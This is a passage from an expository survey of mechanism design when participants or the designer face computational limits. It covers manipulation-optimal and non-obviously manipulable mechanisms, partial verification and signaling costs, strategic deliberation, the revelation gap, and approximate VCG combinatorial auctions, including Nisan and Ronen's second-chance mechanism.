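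Othman and Sandholm defend the strict version by saying that they want a mechanism that does better when people make mistakes, rather than one in which mistakes don't matter. They add that Conitzer and Sandholm also used a strict inequality. This defence is only partly convincing, because the weaker version requires only that swapping one best lie for another change nothing, so it would still allow a gain when people tell the truth or guess badly. But the weaker version wouldn't help designers much. If type $a$ prefers $A$ to $B$ even slightly, and that preference has any weight, one of the two swapped lies does harm.

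The more demanding part of the definition is that it covers every mistake. A designer who could rule out some mistakes would have more freedom in choosing a mechanism.

### Failing to lie well is not honesty

Othman and Sandholm reject the assumption that people who can't find a good lie tell the truth, although it is the easiest way to rule out mistakes. Such people may instead guess or report something arbitrary, and the designer has to accept the result. For example, a bidder in a first-price auction who can't work out the equilibrium still knows that bidding their full value gains nothing, so they will probably guess at a lower bid.

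Research on "not obviously manipulable" mechanisms, a notion that Troyan and Morrill introduced in 2020, is more optimistic. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) explains that a lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. Researchers assume that people who see no obvious lie will be honest. The motivation is evidence from school choice and similar markets that people often fail to notice when lying would benefit them. *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem* (2026) applies the definition to mechanisms that assign people to group activities.

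This kind of obviousness has little to do with computation. In the team example, only the manager sends a message, so each message has only one possible result, which is both its best and its worst. Any profitable lie therefore counts as obvious, even if finding it is NP-hard.

The 2009 version of Othman and Sandholm's paper keeps the requirement that every mistake help the designer. Zou, Gujar and Parkes, in *Tolerable Manipulability in Dynamic Assignment without Money* (2010), call its results essentially negative and propose a weaker condition, which requires their mechanism to outperform truthful ones only if enough participants report honestly instead of manipulating.

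Zou and colleagues study people who arrive one after another, each wanting one item, when no money can change hands. Under some further conditions, the only strategy-proof rule is to let each arrival take their favourite among the remaining items. This can be wasteful. Suppose most people rank three items 1, 2, 3, but the first to arrive ranks them 1, 3, 2. If the first person takes item 1, the next two get their second and third choices, and the average rank is 2. If the first person takes item 3 instead, the others get their first and second choices, and the average is 1.67. Zou and colleagues' scoring rule achieves this by steering people towards items that they like more than most others do. The first person can still get item 1 by claiming to have the same ranking as everyone else.

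If everyone lies optimally, and no item is too far ahead of the next in popularity, the scoring rule produces the same allocation as the strategy-proof rule. In simulations with ten people and ten items, the scoring rule improved the average rank by 10 per cent when everyone was honest and by 5 per cent when half of them lied. It kept some advantage as long as anyone was honest, provided the liars knew how popular each item was. When the liars were systematically wrong about popularity, the scoring rule did better only if fewer than 40 per cent of people lied. Incompetent liars therefore did more damage than competent ones, which is the danger Othman and Sandholm warn about.

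These gains do not depend on computational hardness, since the best lie is simple. A person ranks the item they want first, then the items already taken, then the rest from most to least popular. The mechanism works only if many people choose not to do this, and honest people are worse off when others lie. In the simulations, honest people did better than under the strategy-proof rule only while fewer than about 30 per cent of participants lied.

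### Ruling out only the mistakes people can recognize

Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, make the weaker assumption that people avoid a strategy if they can see that another is better. They call a mechanism simple if everyone can identify their best strategy this way, and complex if someone can't. The obstacle might be computational, because people can't compare two strategies if checking which performs better is infeasible. A complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one if it gives the designer a higher expected payoff however the confused participants choose. It weakly dominates if that payoff is never lower and sometimes higher.

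One of Li and Dworczak's examples comes close to manipulation-optimality. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and bidders can easily see that they should stay in until the price reaches their value. Suppose the auctioneer also lets bidders jump to a higher price. At a price of 30, a bidder who values the item at 100 jumps to 80. If the last rival would have dropped out at 60, the jump costs the winner 20. Bidders who think through the possible cases never jump, so the auctioneer earns the same from them as before and more from the others. The mechanism avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result because Li and Dworczak rule out mistakes that would hurt the auctioneer, such as dropping out too early.

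The extra revenue comes from the bidders who reason least well. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) gives several reasons for simplicity that don't depend on the designer's payoff. For example, simple mechanisms save people mental effort and prevent unfair results when some are more sophisticated than others. Li and Dworczak's argument doesn't affect these reasons.

In other cases the gain comes from participants playing well. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for an item. If neither may be forced to trade and no outside money is available, the only strategy-proof mechanisms set a price that both can accept or refuse. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) describes an alternative that treats this price as a cap and lets the seller lower it. For example, if the cap is 10, the seller's value is 2 and the buyer's is 7, there is no trade at the cap.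 If the seller cuts the price to 6, the item sells and the trade creates a surplus of 5. If the seller cuts it only to 8, there is still no trade, so the seller is no worse off than at 10.

The seller's best price depends on what they believe about the buyer, so the mechanism isn't strategy-proof. But as Li and Dworczak (2020) note in an earlier version of their paper, total surplus can only improve, whatever the seller chooses. This assumes that sellers never name a price below their own value. The assumption is needed because a lower price could lead to a sale to someone who values the item less. Börgers and Smith (2012), in *Robustly Ranking Mechanisms*, had already used the same kind of comparison to rank some mechanisms for trading and voting above those with dominant strategies.

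The price cap is consistent with the revelation principle. For any given beliefs, some direct mechanism that is truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense reproduces its equilibrium. The price cap beats only the strategy-proof mechanisms, which are a smaller class. Its advantage over them allows for some mistakes, because a seller can miss the best price and still do better than under the posted price. Othman and Sandholm's definition allows no such margin, since optimal play only equals the truthful benchmark.

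### Why voting is different

Othman and Sandholm consider their results less disheartening for voting, where the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves few truthful rules besides dictatorships. Voters' mistakes under a manipulable rule can still make the result worse than skilful voting would, but a designer may accept this risk because there is no good truthful alternative.

Li and Dworczak give an example with two voters and three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A voter gets a payoff of 1 from their first choice, ½ from their second and 0 from their third, and all rankings are equally likely. The designer cares about whichever voter does worse and is averse to risk. If voters can't reason case by case about what the other will do, the best simple rule lets one of them decide alone.

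In the complex rule, the first voter can choose $a$, choose $b$, or let the second voter decide between $a$ and $c$. The choice is easy for anyone who ranks $a$ or $b$ first. It is also easy for a voter with the ranking $c, a, b$, who should let the second voter decide, since the result will be their first or second choice. Only a voter with the ranking $c, b, a$ faces a dilemma, because they must either take $b$ for certain or risk getting $a$ for a chance of $c$. Whichever they choose, the designer's expected payoff is higher than under the dictatorship.

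The guarantee does not cover every mistake. If voters with the ranking $c, b, a$ chose $a$, their last choice, the designer would do worse than under the dictatorship. So these voters must avoid $a$, but they don't need to work out which of the other two options is better.

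## When some reports are out of reach or too costly

Li and Dworczak's designer can disregard mistakes that people recognize as mistakes. A designer might also want to disregard lies that people can't find. If a manager without a favourite can't realistically find a friendless team, then naming one is not really among the manager's options. Green and Laffont (1986) had already modelled restricted options like this in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, where the messages available to a participant depend on their real type. This is usually called partial verification, because it is as if the centre could disprove some false reports but not others. For example, a customer can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier.

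Under partial verification, the revelation principle can fail even if everyone has unlimited computing power.

### Three types and two outcomes

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, give an example with three types, who could be weak, sound and strong applicants for a loan. Everyone prefers outcome A (the loan) to outcome B (no loan). Each applicant except the strongest can look slightly better than they are:

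| Real type | Possible reports | Outcome the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | 1 or 2 | B |
| 2 (sound) | 2 or 3 | A |
| 3 (strong) | 3 | A |

A truthful rule that treated type 2 correctly would give A, the loan, to anyone who reports 2. Type 1 would then report 2 and also get A. But if the designer gives A only to people who report 3, type 2 reports 3 and gets A, while type 1 can't report 3. Everyone gets the outcome the designer wants, although type 2 has to lie.

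Even with lotteries, a truthful rule can't do as well as the other rule. To keep type 1 honest, it must give type 1 at least as high a chance of A as type 2. To keep type 2 honest, it must give type 2 at least as high a chance of A as type 3. If the designer counts one point for each type that gets the right outcome, a truthful rule scores at most 2, while the other rule scores 3.

The simulation in the proof of the revelation principle fails here because it gives people access to messages they couldn't send themselves. The centre would enter a 3 for anyone who reports 2, so type 1, who can't report 3, could get a 3 entered by reporting 2.

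Green and Laffont identified when this problem can't arise. Their nested range condition requires that if type $a$ can report $b$, and type $b$ can report $x$, then $a$ can also report $x$:

$$a \to b \;\text{ and }\; b \to x \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; a \to x.$$

Suppose type $b$ used to send $x$, and the centre now sends $x$ for anyone who reports $b$. Type $a$ could get the same result by reporting $b$, but under the condition $a$ could already have sent $x$ and preferred not to. The loan example violates the condition, because 1 can report 2 and 2 can report 3, but 1 can't report 3. Arrival times satisfy it, because if someone who arrives at noon can pretend to arrive at one, and someone who arrives at one can pretend to arrive at two, then someone who arrives at noon can also pretend to arrive at two.

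The team example also satisfies the condition if managers can name a friendless team only when it is their favourite. The ideal rule is then truthful, because a manager without a favourite has no profitable lie, and the example is no longer a counterexample to the revelation principle. But this assumes that the search for a friendless team always fails, when it only usually does. Conitzer and Sandholm's guarantee is more useful to a designer because it also covers a manager whose search succeeds.

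Limited computation could easily produce patterns like the one in the loan example. Someone who looks for a good lie by making small changes to the truth may find nearby lies and miss distant ones. If every type searches this way, the nested range condition fails.

### Lies that cost something

Most lies are possible but take some money or effort. In *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, a thesis that extends joint work with Conitzer, Kephart (2017) therefore gives type $a$ a cost $c(a,b)$, in money or effort, for reporting $b$. Honest reports have zero cost. In ordinary mechanism design every lie also has zero cost, and under partial verification each lie's cost is either zero or infinite. A lie that takes a lot of computing has a positive, finite cost.

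In Kephart's introductory example, Pam wants to sell Beth a crate of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept the crate unless it is rotten, but can only judge it by its appearance, which Pam can improve with dyes and scents:

| Real condition | Cost of looking fresh | Cost of looking decent | Cost of looking rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
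| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale is worth 20 to Pam. If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam spends 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and gains 10. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, making a rotten crate look fresh costs Pam more than the sale is worth. Pam still spends 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, and Beth accepts it. So Beth always makes the right decision, which no truthful rule without payments can achieve.

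Kephart works out which costs preserve the revelation principle whatever people's preferences are. Without payments, the condition is very strict. If type $b$ can imitate $x$ at any finite cost, then imitating $x$ must cost type $a$ no more than imitating $b$. When every lie is possible, all the lies a type could tell must therefore cost it the same.

With payments, it is enough that

$$c(a,x) \le c(a,b) + c(b,x),$$

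so that imitating $x$ directly never costs more than the two separate steps added together. The designer can then let $b$ report honestly and lower $b$'s payment by the amount that $b$ used to spend on imitating $x$. This leaves $b$ exactly as well off as before, and the inequality ensures that $a$ has no new reason to imitate $b$.

The produce example violates this inequality, since 30 is more than 10 + 10. But a violation means only that the principle fails for some preferences, and with Pam and Beth's preferences a payment helps. Beth could accept decent-looking crates at a discount of 10. Pam would then have no reason to disguise anything, because making a rotten crate look decent would bring in 20 but cost her 10 in dye and 10 in discount. Pam is as well off as under the non-truthful rule, and Beth gets the 10 that Pam would have spent on dyeing a decent crate.

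Payments aren't always enough. In another of Kephart's examples, a city stocks food banks in four districts and wants residents of every district to be equally well off. The best truthful plan scores 30 on the city's measure of who should eat what. A plan that leads one district's residents to travel to another district's food bank scores 35, even though travelling is a burden.

### The designer's harder problem

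A designer can find the best truthful mechanism by writing an inequality for every lie that some type could tell and choosing the best rule that satisfies them all. If the rule may use lotteries and the number of participants is fixed, a computer can do this quickly. Without the revelation principle, the designer also has to work out which report each type should make. The loan example has only four possible combinations of reports, but 30 types with two possible reports each have more than a billion. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding an optimal mechanism when the revelation principle doesn't hold is NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and everyone has the same preferences.

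Some design problems are hard even with the revelation principle. Zhang and colleagues find that if preferences differ and the designer can't use lotteries, computing the best truthful mechanism can be NP-hard with only three outcomes.

Kephart discusses a proposal by Strausz that saves the principle by reinterpreting it. Participants first announce their type, which has no reporting cost, and the centre then asks each for the report they would have made in the original mechanism. In the loan example, an applicant would admit to being type 2, and the centre would ask them to present themselves as type 3. A type 1 applicant making the same claim couldn't comply. If the second step counts as part of the outcome, everyone has been truthful. Kephart objects that the designer still has to know which report to request from each type, and finding that out is the NP-hard part.

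A designer who can't find a perfect rule may still find a good one. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) is motivated partly by proposals for AI systems to debate before a human judge. It describes a politician who consults two rival economists but has time to check only four historical examples from each. If one economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, both can supply four, so counting examples doesn't help. In debates of this general kind, it is NP-hard to decide whether a rule exists that always picks the right side.

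But the politician can rank all possible sets of four examples at random, announce the ranking, and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. One economist has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the economist with less evidence wins about once in 500 debates. The rule favors the economist with more sets to choose from, so the politician doesn't need a full report from either.

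### Asking one question at a time

The loan applicants could all report their real type with no effort, but in many mechanisms an honest report takes a lot of computation and communication. Conitzer and Sandholm show that a mechanism with several steps can sometimes reduce both from exponential to linear.

For example, suppose a client wants a house with a specific combination of 20 yes-or-no options, which allow 1,048,576 possible designs. The price is fixed, and the builder can work out whether any design would be profitable. In a direct mechanism, both report at the same time, so the builder has to evaluate and report on every design. In a two-step mechanism, the client names a design, which takes 20 bits, and the builder answers yes or no. Each additional option doubles the length of the builder's report in the direct mechanism but adds only one bit to the two-step exchange. Both are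 honest because the client has no use for any other design and the builder wants only profitable work.

Ascending auctions save effort in a similar way. The winner only needs to know that the item is worth more than the current price and never has to work out its exact value.

Course slides from Duke University describe a method for Bucklin voting, which finds the smallest $k$ for which a majority of voters rank the same candidate among their top $k$, and elects that candidate. The centre finds $k$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With eight candidates, it first asks each voter for their top four. In the slides' example with three voters, some candidates appear in a majority of these lists, so the centre asks for the top two, where no candidate has a majority. It then asks for the top three, where only candidate C has a majority, so C wins. With $m$ candidates, this method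 takes at most $2m$ bits per voter, compared with roughly $m \log_2 m$ for a complete ranking. This saves very little with eight candidates, but makes the messages more than four times shorter with a thousand.

Multi-step mechanisms have a strategic disadvantage because people can base their answers on what others have already said. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction announce their bids in turn, and the second has decided to bid 1,000 if the first bid is above 50 and 0 otherwise. A first bidder with a value of 80 should then bid 50. Bidding honestly is still the best reply to an honest opponent, but the auction is no longer strategy-proof.

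### When a full report is never worth sending

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass construct a game in which no mechanism can make full honesty an equilibrium. Two players each have a long number, say 1,000 bits. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most 10 places. Each player gets 1 if they correctly guess which is the case and have sent fewer than 12 bits, and 0 otherwise.

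If both players send their first 11 bits to a mediator, the mediator can tell them the answer. Two different numbers agree in at most 10 places, so at least one of the 11 bits must differ. Sending 11 bits and trusting the mediator is therefore an equilibrium. Sending all 1,000 bits yields a payoff of 0, whatever the mediator does. Halpern and Pass write the limit of 12 bits into the payoffs, so the example proves that the revelation principle can fail, but not that it fails under realistic limits.

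In their general model, each player chooses a program, and utility depends on both the program's output and the resources it uses. Some games then have no equilibrium, so the revelation principle has none to simulate. In rock-paper-scissors, the only ordinary equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose randomizing uses more resources than making a fixed choice, and this lowers the player's utility. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice does at least as well as randomizing and uses fewer resources, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. Two fixed choices aren't an equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch and win.

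In the model, players lose utility for running a program but not for working out which program is best. Halpern and Pass note that when a designer has already recommended a strategy, the deduction can include the effort of finding a replacement. A designer who relies on profitable lies being hard to find needs this deduction. Honesty can then be an equilibrium even though a better report exists, because the effort of finding that report reduces utility by more than the report would add.

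### People who have to work out their own preferences

In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm consider participants who don't yet know their own type. Their example is two delivery companies bidding for an extra job. To find out what the job would cost, a company has to plan its best routes with and without the job, and both problems are NP-hard. A company with little time has to stop early and base its bid on a rough answer.

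Larson and Sandholm therefore define a participant's strategy to cover what to compute as well as what to bid. In a deliberation equilibrium, each participant's strategy is a best reply to the others. Larson and Sandholm found that in all the common auctions they studied, participants sometimes spend effort working out a rival's value, a practice they call strategic deliberation.

A small calculation shows why this can pay off even in a second-price auction. Suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to be 0 or 60, and it costs 4 to find out which. The rival bids honestly and has a value of 20 or 100, also with equal probability, which the bidder can find out for 1. The bidder has three sensible plans:

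- Bid the average value of 30 without computing anything. This wins only against a rival with a value of 20, for an expected gain of $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 5$.
- Compute one's own value and bid it. This wins if the value is 60 and the rival's is 20, for an expected gain of $\tfrac14 \cdot 40 - 4 = 6$.
- Look at the rival's value, and compute one's own only if the rival's is 20. The expected gain is $\tfrac14 \cdot 40 - 1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 7$.

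The last plan is best because a rival with a value of 100 will win anyway, so there is no point in spending computation to learn one's own value. Honest bidding is still optimal once the computing is done. But what a bidder should compute depends on the rival, so bidders in a second-price auction now have to think about each other.

A version of the revelation principle still holds if each participant hands over their algorithms, their computing costs and the data for their problem, and the centre does all the computing and charges them for it. Larson and Sandholm, in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, consider it unreasonable to expect participants to communicate all this. The centre would also need enough computing power to work out everyone's preferences as well as the outcome, and in some auctions it can already only approximate the outcome.

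They therefore look for mechanisms with four more practical properties:

- **Non-deliberative:** the centre doesn't do the participants' computing for them.
- **Deliberation-proof:** in equilibrium, nobody has a reason to compute a rival's value.
- **Non-deceiving:** nobody has a reason to send a report that would rule out the value they actually computed.
- **Sensitive:** every participant can affect the outcome.

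A lottery that ignores all messages has every property except sensitivity. Larson and Sandholm prove that no mechanism has all four properties in every situation if participants report only what they know about their values. The result covers sealed bids, posted prices and ascending auctions. Bidders in an ascending auction learn something about their rivals just by seeing who is still in, but this isn't always enough to stop them from investigating each other.

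The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it only rules out mechanisms that meet the requirements in every situation. In the calculation above, a bidder who had to pay more than 2 to learn the rival's value would skip that step and compute their own. An auction can therefore be deliberation-proof when competitors know little about each other's business. Larson and Sandholm also suggest relaxing the requirements, for example by having the centre advise participants on when to compute, or pay those who can compute cheaply to do it for everyone.

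### When participants know more than the designer

The revelation principle can also fail when participants know the prior but the designer doesn't. The participants can still play their equilibrium strategies, but the designer can't simulate those strategies as the proof requires.

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reviews mechanisms that a designer has to choose without knowing the prior. Each mechanism's guarantee is the share it achieves, under the least favourable prior, of what the best mechanism designed for that prior would achieve. Let $\rho_{\text{all}}$ be the best guarantee that any mechanism offers, and $\rho_{\text{truthful}}$ the best that is possible if participants report only their own types and honesty is an equilibrium under every prior. The revelation gap is the fraction of the guarantee that the designer loses by insisting on truthfulness:

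$$1 - \frac{\rho_{\text{truthful}}}{\rho_{\text{all}}}.$$

For trade between one buyer and one seller without outside subsidies, the gap is 1, the largest possible. A simple non-truthful mechanism establishes this. A coin toss picks the buyer or the seller to name a price, which the other can accept or refuse. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, this guarantees at least half of the gains from trade that the best mechanism for the prior would achieve. This is because someone who knows the prior and can make a final offer does at least as well as under any other mechanism. Each side makes the offer half the time, so together they receive at least half of the best mechanism's total.

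No truthful mechanism guarantees any positive share. Honesty would have to be an equilibrium even under a prior that leaves no uncertainty about the other side's type, so the mechanism has to be strategy-proof. Without subsidies, that leaves only posted prices, possibly drawn at random. If the range of possible prices is divided into a thousand intervals, at least one of them has no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the price. When the cost is at the bottom of that interval and the value is at the top, the parties should always trade but almost never do. Narrower intervals can bring the share arbitrarily close to zero.

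The truthful mechanism does much better under less extreme priors, provided the designer knows roughly what costs and values to expect. If cost and value are both uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value $v$ offers $v/2$ and a seller with cost $c$ asks for $(1+c)/2$. Whichever of them makes the offer, the expected gain from trade is 1/8, which is eight ninths of the 9/64 that the best mechanism achieves. A posted price of ½ also yields 1/8. But if cost and value are uniform between 0 and 100, buyers and sellers adjust their offers and still achieve eight ninths of the best possible gain, while a posted price of ½ achieves less than 2 per cent of it.

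The designer could also ask participants to report the prior and compare their answers. Whitmeyer shows that such reports can restore the revelation principle for an optimistic designer, which suggests that the gap comes from letting people report only their own types. Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, accept that mechanisms with several participants can come close to the optimum in this way, but call them complicated and arguably impractical. They also acknowledge that their own approach has a drawback, since non-truthful mechanisms generally need participants who know the prior, while truthful ones that ask only for types do not.

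The coin-toss mechanism also needs participants who can work out their best offer. A seller who misjudges the buyer's likely value may ask too much and lose a profitable sale. The guarantee of one half then no longer holds.

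## Auctions in which the centre can only approximate the best allocation

In the team example, a centre that can't solve an NP-hard problem can't run the best truthful mechanism. The same difficulty arises in real markets with combinatorial auctions, where the centre sells many items at once and people bid on bundles because an item's value to them can depend on what else they get. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives the example of a buyer who would pay 200 dollars for a television and 150 for a video recorder, but 450 for both.

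The centre usually aims for the allocation with the highest social welfare, which is NP-hard to find. With many items, it therefore has to use an allocation that a fast algorithm can find, and the standard payments then no longer make honesty a best strategy.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to many items. Bidders report what each bundle is worth to them, and the centre chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays the amount by which their participation reduces the total reported value of what the others get.

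Let $w_j$ be bidder $j$'s report, $v_i$ bidder $i$'s true values, $k(w)$ the chosen allocation, and $k(w_{-i})$ the allocation the centre would have chosen without $i$. Bidder $i$'s utility is

$$\Big[v_i(k(w)) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k(w))\Big] - \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k(w_{-i})).$$

The bracketed expression is social welfare, calculated from $i$'s true values and the others' reported values. The last term doesn't depend on $i$'s report, so $i$ wants the centre to make the bracketed expression as large as possible. An honest report leads the centre to do this, provided that it finds the true maximum.

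### A greedy rule

Suppose bidder 1 wants items a and b together and values them at 10, bidder 2 values a at 9, and bidder 3 values b at 9. The best allocation gives a to bidder 2 and b to bidder 3, for a welfare of 18. But the centre uses a greedy rule, which goes through the bids from highest to lowest and grants each one if its items are still available. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 comes first and gets both items, for a welfare of 10.

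Now suppose bidder 2 bids 11. Bidder 2 comes first and gets a, which makes bidder 1's bundle unavailable, so bidder 3 gets b. To work out bidder 2's payment, the centre runs the greedy rule again without bidder 2, and bidder 1 wins with a bid of 10. The others get only 9 between them when bidder 2 takes part, so bidder 2 pays the difference of 1 and gains 8.

Welfare also rises by 8, from 10 to 18. Under VCG payments, a lie always changes the liar's utility by the same amount as it changes the bracketed expression above. If bidder 3 valued b at only 0.5, bidder 2's bid of 11 would lower welfare from 10 to 9.5, and bidder 2 would pay 9.5 for an item worth 9. So bidder 2 needs some idea of the other bids before telling this lie.

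Honest bidders can also lose money. When everyone is honest, bidder 1 wins two items worth 10 in total but has to pay 18, because the other bidders would have got a total value of 18 without bidder 1. This can't happen if the centre finds the best allocation.

The centre could make honesty a best strategy again by charging each winner the lowest bid with which they would still have won. Bidder 2 would then pay 10 after bidding 11, and lose 1. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, shows that VCG payments do not make honesty a best strategy under a greedy allocation rule, but that another payment scheme does if each bidder wants only a single bundle. In the example, however, welfare would stay at 10, because no bidder would have a reason to correct the centre's mistake.

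Nisan and Ronen prove that almost every approximation algorithm has this problem with VCG payments. The exceptions, in effect, fix a set of allocations in advance and always find the best one in the set. For example, the centre could sell all the items as one lot to whoever values it most. This is truthful, but it can leave a bidder without an item that nobody else wants. That can happen whenever the set leaves out an allocation. Suppose each bidder wants only the bundle they would get in the missing allocation. Since the centre can't choose that allocation, at least one bidder misses an item that is worthless to everyone else.

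### The second-chance mechanism

Since a lie pays only if it helps the algorithm find a better allocation, Nisan and Ronen let bidders help it without lying. Their second-chance mechanism works as follows:

1. The centre publishes its allocation algorithm and a time limit.
2. Bidders report their values and may also submit an appeal function. This is a program that takes everyone's reports and returns an altered set of reports, on which the bidder expects the algorithm to do better.
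3. The centre runs the algorithm on the original reports, and then once for each appeal on the altered reports.
4. The centre calculates the welfare of all these allocations from the original reports and chooses the best.
5. The centre charges VCG payments based on the chosen allocation.

In the example, bidder 2 honestly reports 9 and submits an appeal that changes the 9 to 11. The original reports lead to an allocation worth 10. The altered ones lead to an allocation worth 18 according to the original reports, so the centre chooses it. Bidder 2 pays 1 and gains 8, as before, but without lying. Bidder 2 also no longer takes any risk, because if bidder 3's value were 0.5, the appeal would produce an allocation worth 9.5 and the centre would keep the original one.

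If nobody appeals, bidder 1 still wins and pays 18. To prevent this, Nisan and Ronen have the centre also run the algorithm with each bidder left out in turn and consider the resulting allocations. An honest bidder then never has negative utility. In this example, leaving out bidder 1 produces the allocation worth 18, so the appeal is unnecessary.

Appeals are still useful in larger auctions. Suppose the auction also includes items c and d, and three more bidders whose preferences for them match the original bidders' preferences for the original items. The greedy rule gives both pairs to the bidders who want pairs, for a welfare of 20. Leaving out one of these bidders raises welfare to 28, and an appeal that leaves out both raises it to 36.

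But the centre now loses money. Without the bidder who wants a, the greedy rule would have given the others a total value of 20. They get 27, so the centre owes this bidder 7. Across all six bidders it pays out 44, more than the items are worth to the people who get them. Nisan and Ronen aim for welfare, not revenue, and they leave several questions about payments open.

### What "feasibly truthful" means

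Honesty is not a dominant strategy in the second-chance mechanism, because if some other input would have led the algorithm to a better allocation, a bidder with complete information and unlimited computing power would have done better by finding that input. Nisan and Ronen instead ask whether bidders know of any strategy better than honesty.

A revision function represents a bidder's knowledge of how to respond to the others. For each situation it covers, it gives the action the bidder would switch to. An action, which consists of a report and an appeal, is feasibly dominant if it does at least as well as the bidder's own alternative in each of those situations. It is feasibly truthful if the report is also honest. Similarly, if Alice and Bob submit programs to play chess for them, Alice's program is feasibly dominant if she knows of no program of Bob's against which she would rather have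 submitted a different one.

A bidder can make an honest report feasibly truthful by turning the lies they would have told into an appeal, which tries those lies against the others' reports. The centre then considers every allocation the lies could have produced and judges each by the bidder's true values, so the bidder does at least as well as by lying.

The proof assumes that bidders study the algorithm and the others' possible reports, but not the others' appeals. Nisan and Ronen consider this reasonable because the set of possible appeals is huge and has no apparent structure. The proof also assumes that bidders can work out their response about as quickly as the algorithm runs, and that the time limit is long enough for an appeal to repeat this work. A second version of the proof covers bidders who consider a limited number of the others' appeals, but it needs a longer time limit. If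 each of $n$ bidders considers about $n^d$ appeals that each take about $n^d$ steps, the limit has to be about $n^{2d}$ steps.

A bidder with a better search algorithm can build it into an appeal, as long as it runs within the time limit. The bidder's gain equals the rise in welfare, so the designer has no reason to object. If the search takes too long, the bidder can run it before the auction, using a guess about the other bidders' reports. A bidder who can predict the others' appeals might also gain by reporting falsely, because that changes the input to those appeals. Nisan and Ronen don't know whether bidders could make such predictions, and they had not tested the mechanism when they published it.

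If the other bidders are honest, a bidder who searches for a profitable lie and finds one raises welfare by telling it. In Conitzer and Sandholm's team example, by contrast, welfare is highest when the manager's search fails. If every search fails in the auction, honest bidders still get an allocation at least as good as the one the centre's algorithm finds by itself.

Welfare can fall when several bidders lie at once. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value their items at 4 each but both bid 11. They win and pay nothing, because neither bidder's presence reduces what the others appear to get. Welfare is then 8 instead of 10. The same bids would win and pay nothing even if the centre always found the best allocation, so this is a weakness of VCG payments in general.

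### Ruling out only strategies that bidders can easily improve

A designer can also guarantee approximately optimal welfare without predicting a single strategy for each bidder. *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov, 2009) calls this approach algorithmic implementation in undominated strategies. It requires a set of strategies with two properties. Every combination of strategies from the set must lead to welfare within a stated factor of the optimum, and a bidder who plans to use a strategy outside the set must be able to quickly find one inside it that never does worse.

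In their auction, all bids start at 1. In each round, the centre uses an approximation algorithm to choose provisional winners, but keeps the previous winners if their bids add up to more. The losers must then double their bids or drop out permanently. When only winners are left, they pay their last bids. With the greedy rule and the three bidders from the example, bidder 1 drops out rather than raise its bid from 8 to 16. Bidders 2 and 3 then win and pay 8 each, and welfare is 18.

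If everyone knows which bundle each bidder wants, a bidder does best to keep doubling their bid as long as the new bid is below their value. Babaioff and colleagues' main result is for bidders who would accept any of several bundles, value them equally, and keep both the bundles and the value private. For example, a bidder might want a connection between two points in a network and not care which route it takes.

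A losing bidder can then commit to a smaller bundle. This may avoid another doubling, but the bidder gives up the alternatives, so either choice can turn out to be a mistake. The guarantee requires only that bidders:

- never bid more than their value;
- don't drop out while they could still afford to double;
- commit to an available bundle that they want when they would otherwise be certain to lose.

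Welfare is then within a factor of about $\sqrt{m}\,\log^2 v_{\max}$ of the optimum, where $m$ is the number of items and $v_{\max}$ is the highest value. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can achieve a factor substantially better than $\sqrt m$, even with honest bidders.

Cai, Thomas and Weinberg (2019), in *Implementation in Advised Strategies*, start with a truthful auction in which bidders may be unable to compute their best choice. The centre posts a price for each item, and bidders arrive one at a time and choose from the items that are left. They can't influence the prices they face, so choosing their favourite bundle at those prices is a dominant strategy. But finding this bundle can be NP-hard, even for bidders with submodular values, for whom an extra item is worth less the more they already have.

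The designer therefore provides an advice program. Bidders enter the bundle they intend to buy, and the program returns either the same bundle or one that gives them higher utility. To find an alternative, it goes through the items in any order and adds each one that would raise the bundle's value by at least twice the item's price. Bidders count as following the advice if the program would not have improved the bundle they buy. They don't have to use the program, as long as they do at least as well as it would.

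If the centre knew suitable prices, the auction would guarantee half of the best possible welfare when bidders choose perfectly, and a quarter when they follow the advice. The proof has two cases for each item in the best allocation. If the item sells, its price counts towards welfare. If it doesn't, it was available to the bidder who receives it in the best allocation, so that bidder must have found a reasonably good bundle without it.

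In practice the centre has to learn the prices from the bidders, which makes the guarantee weaker. For submodular bidders who follow the advice, welfare is within a factor of about $(\log\log m)^3$ of the optimum. This matches the original auction's guarantee for bidders who chose perfectly.

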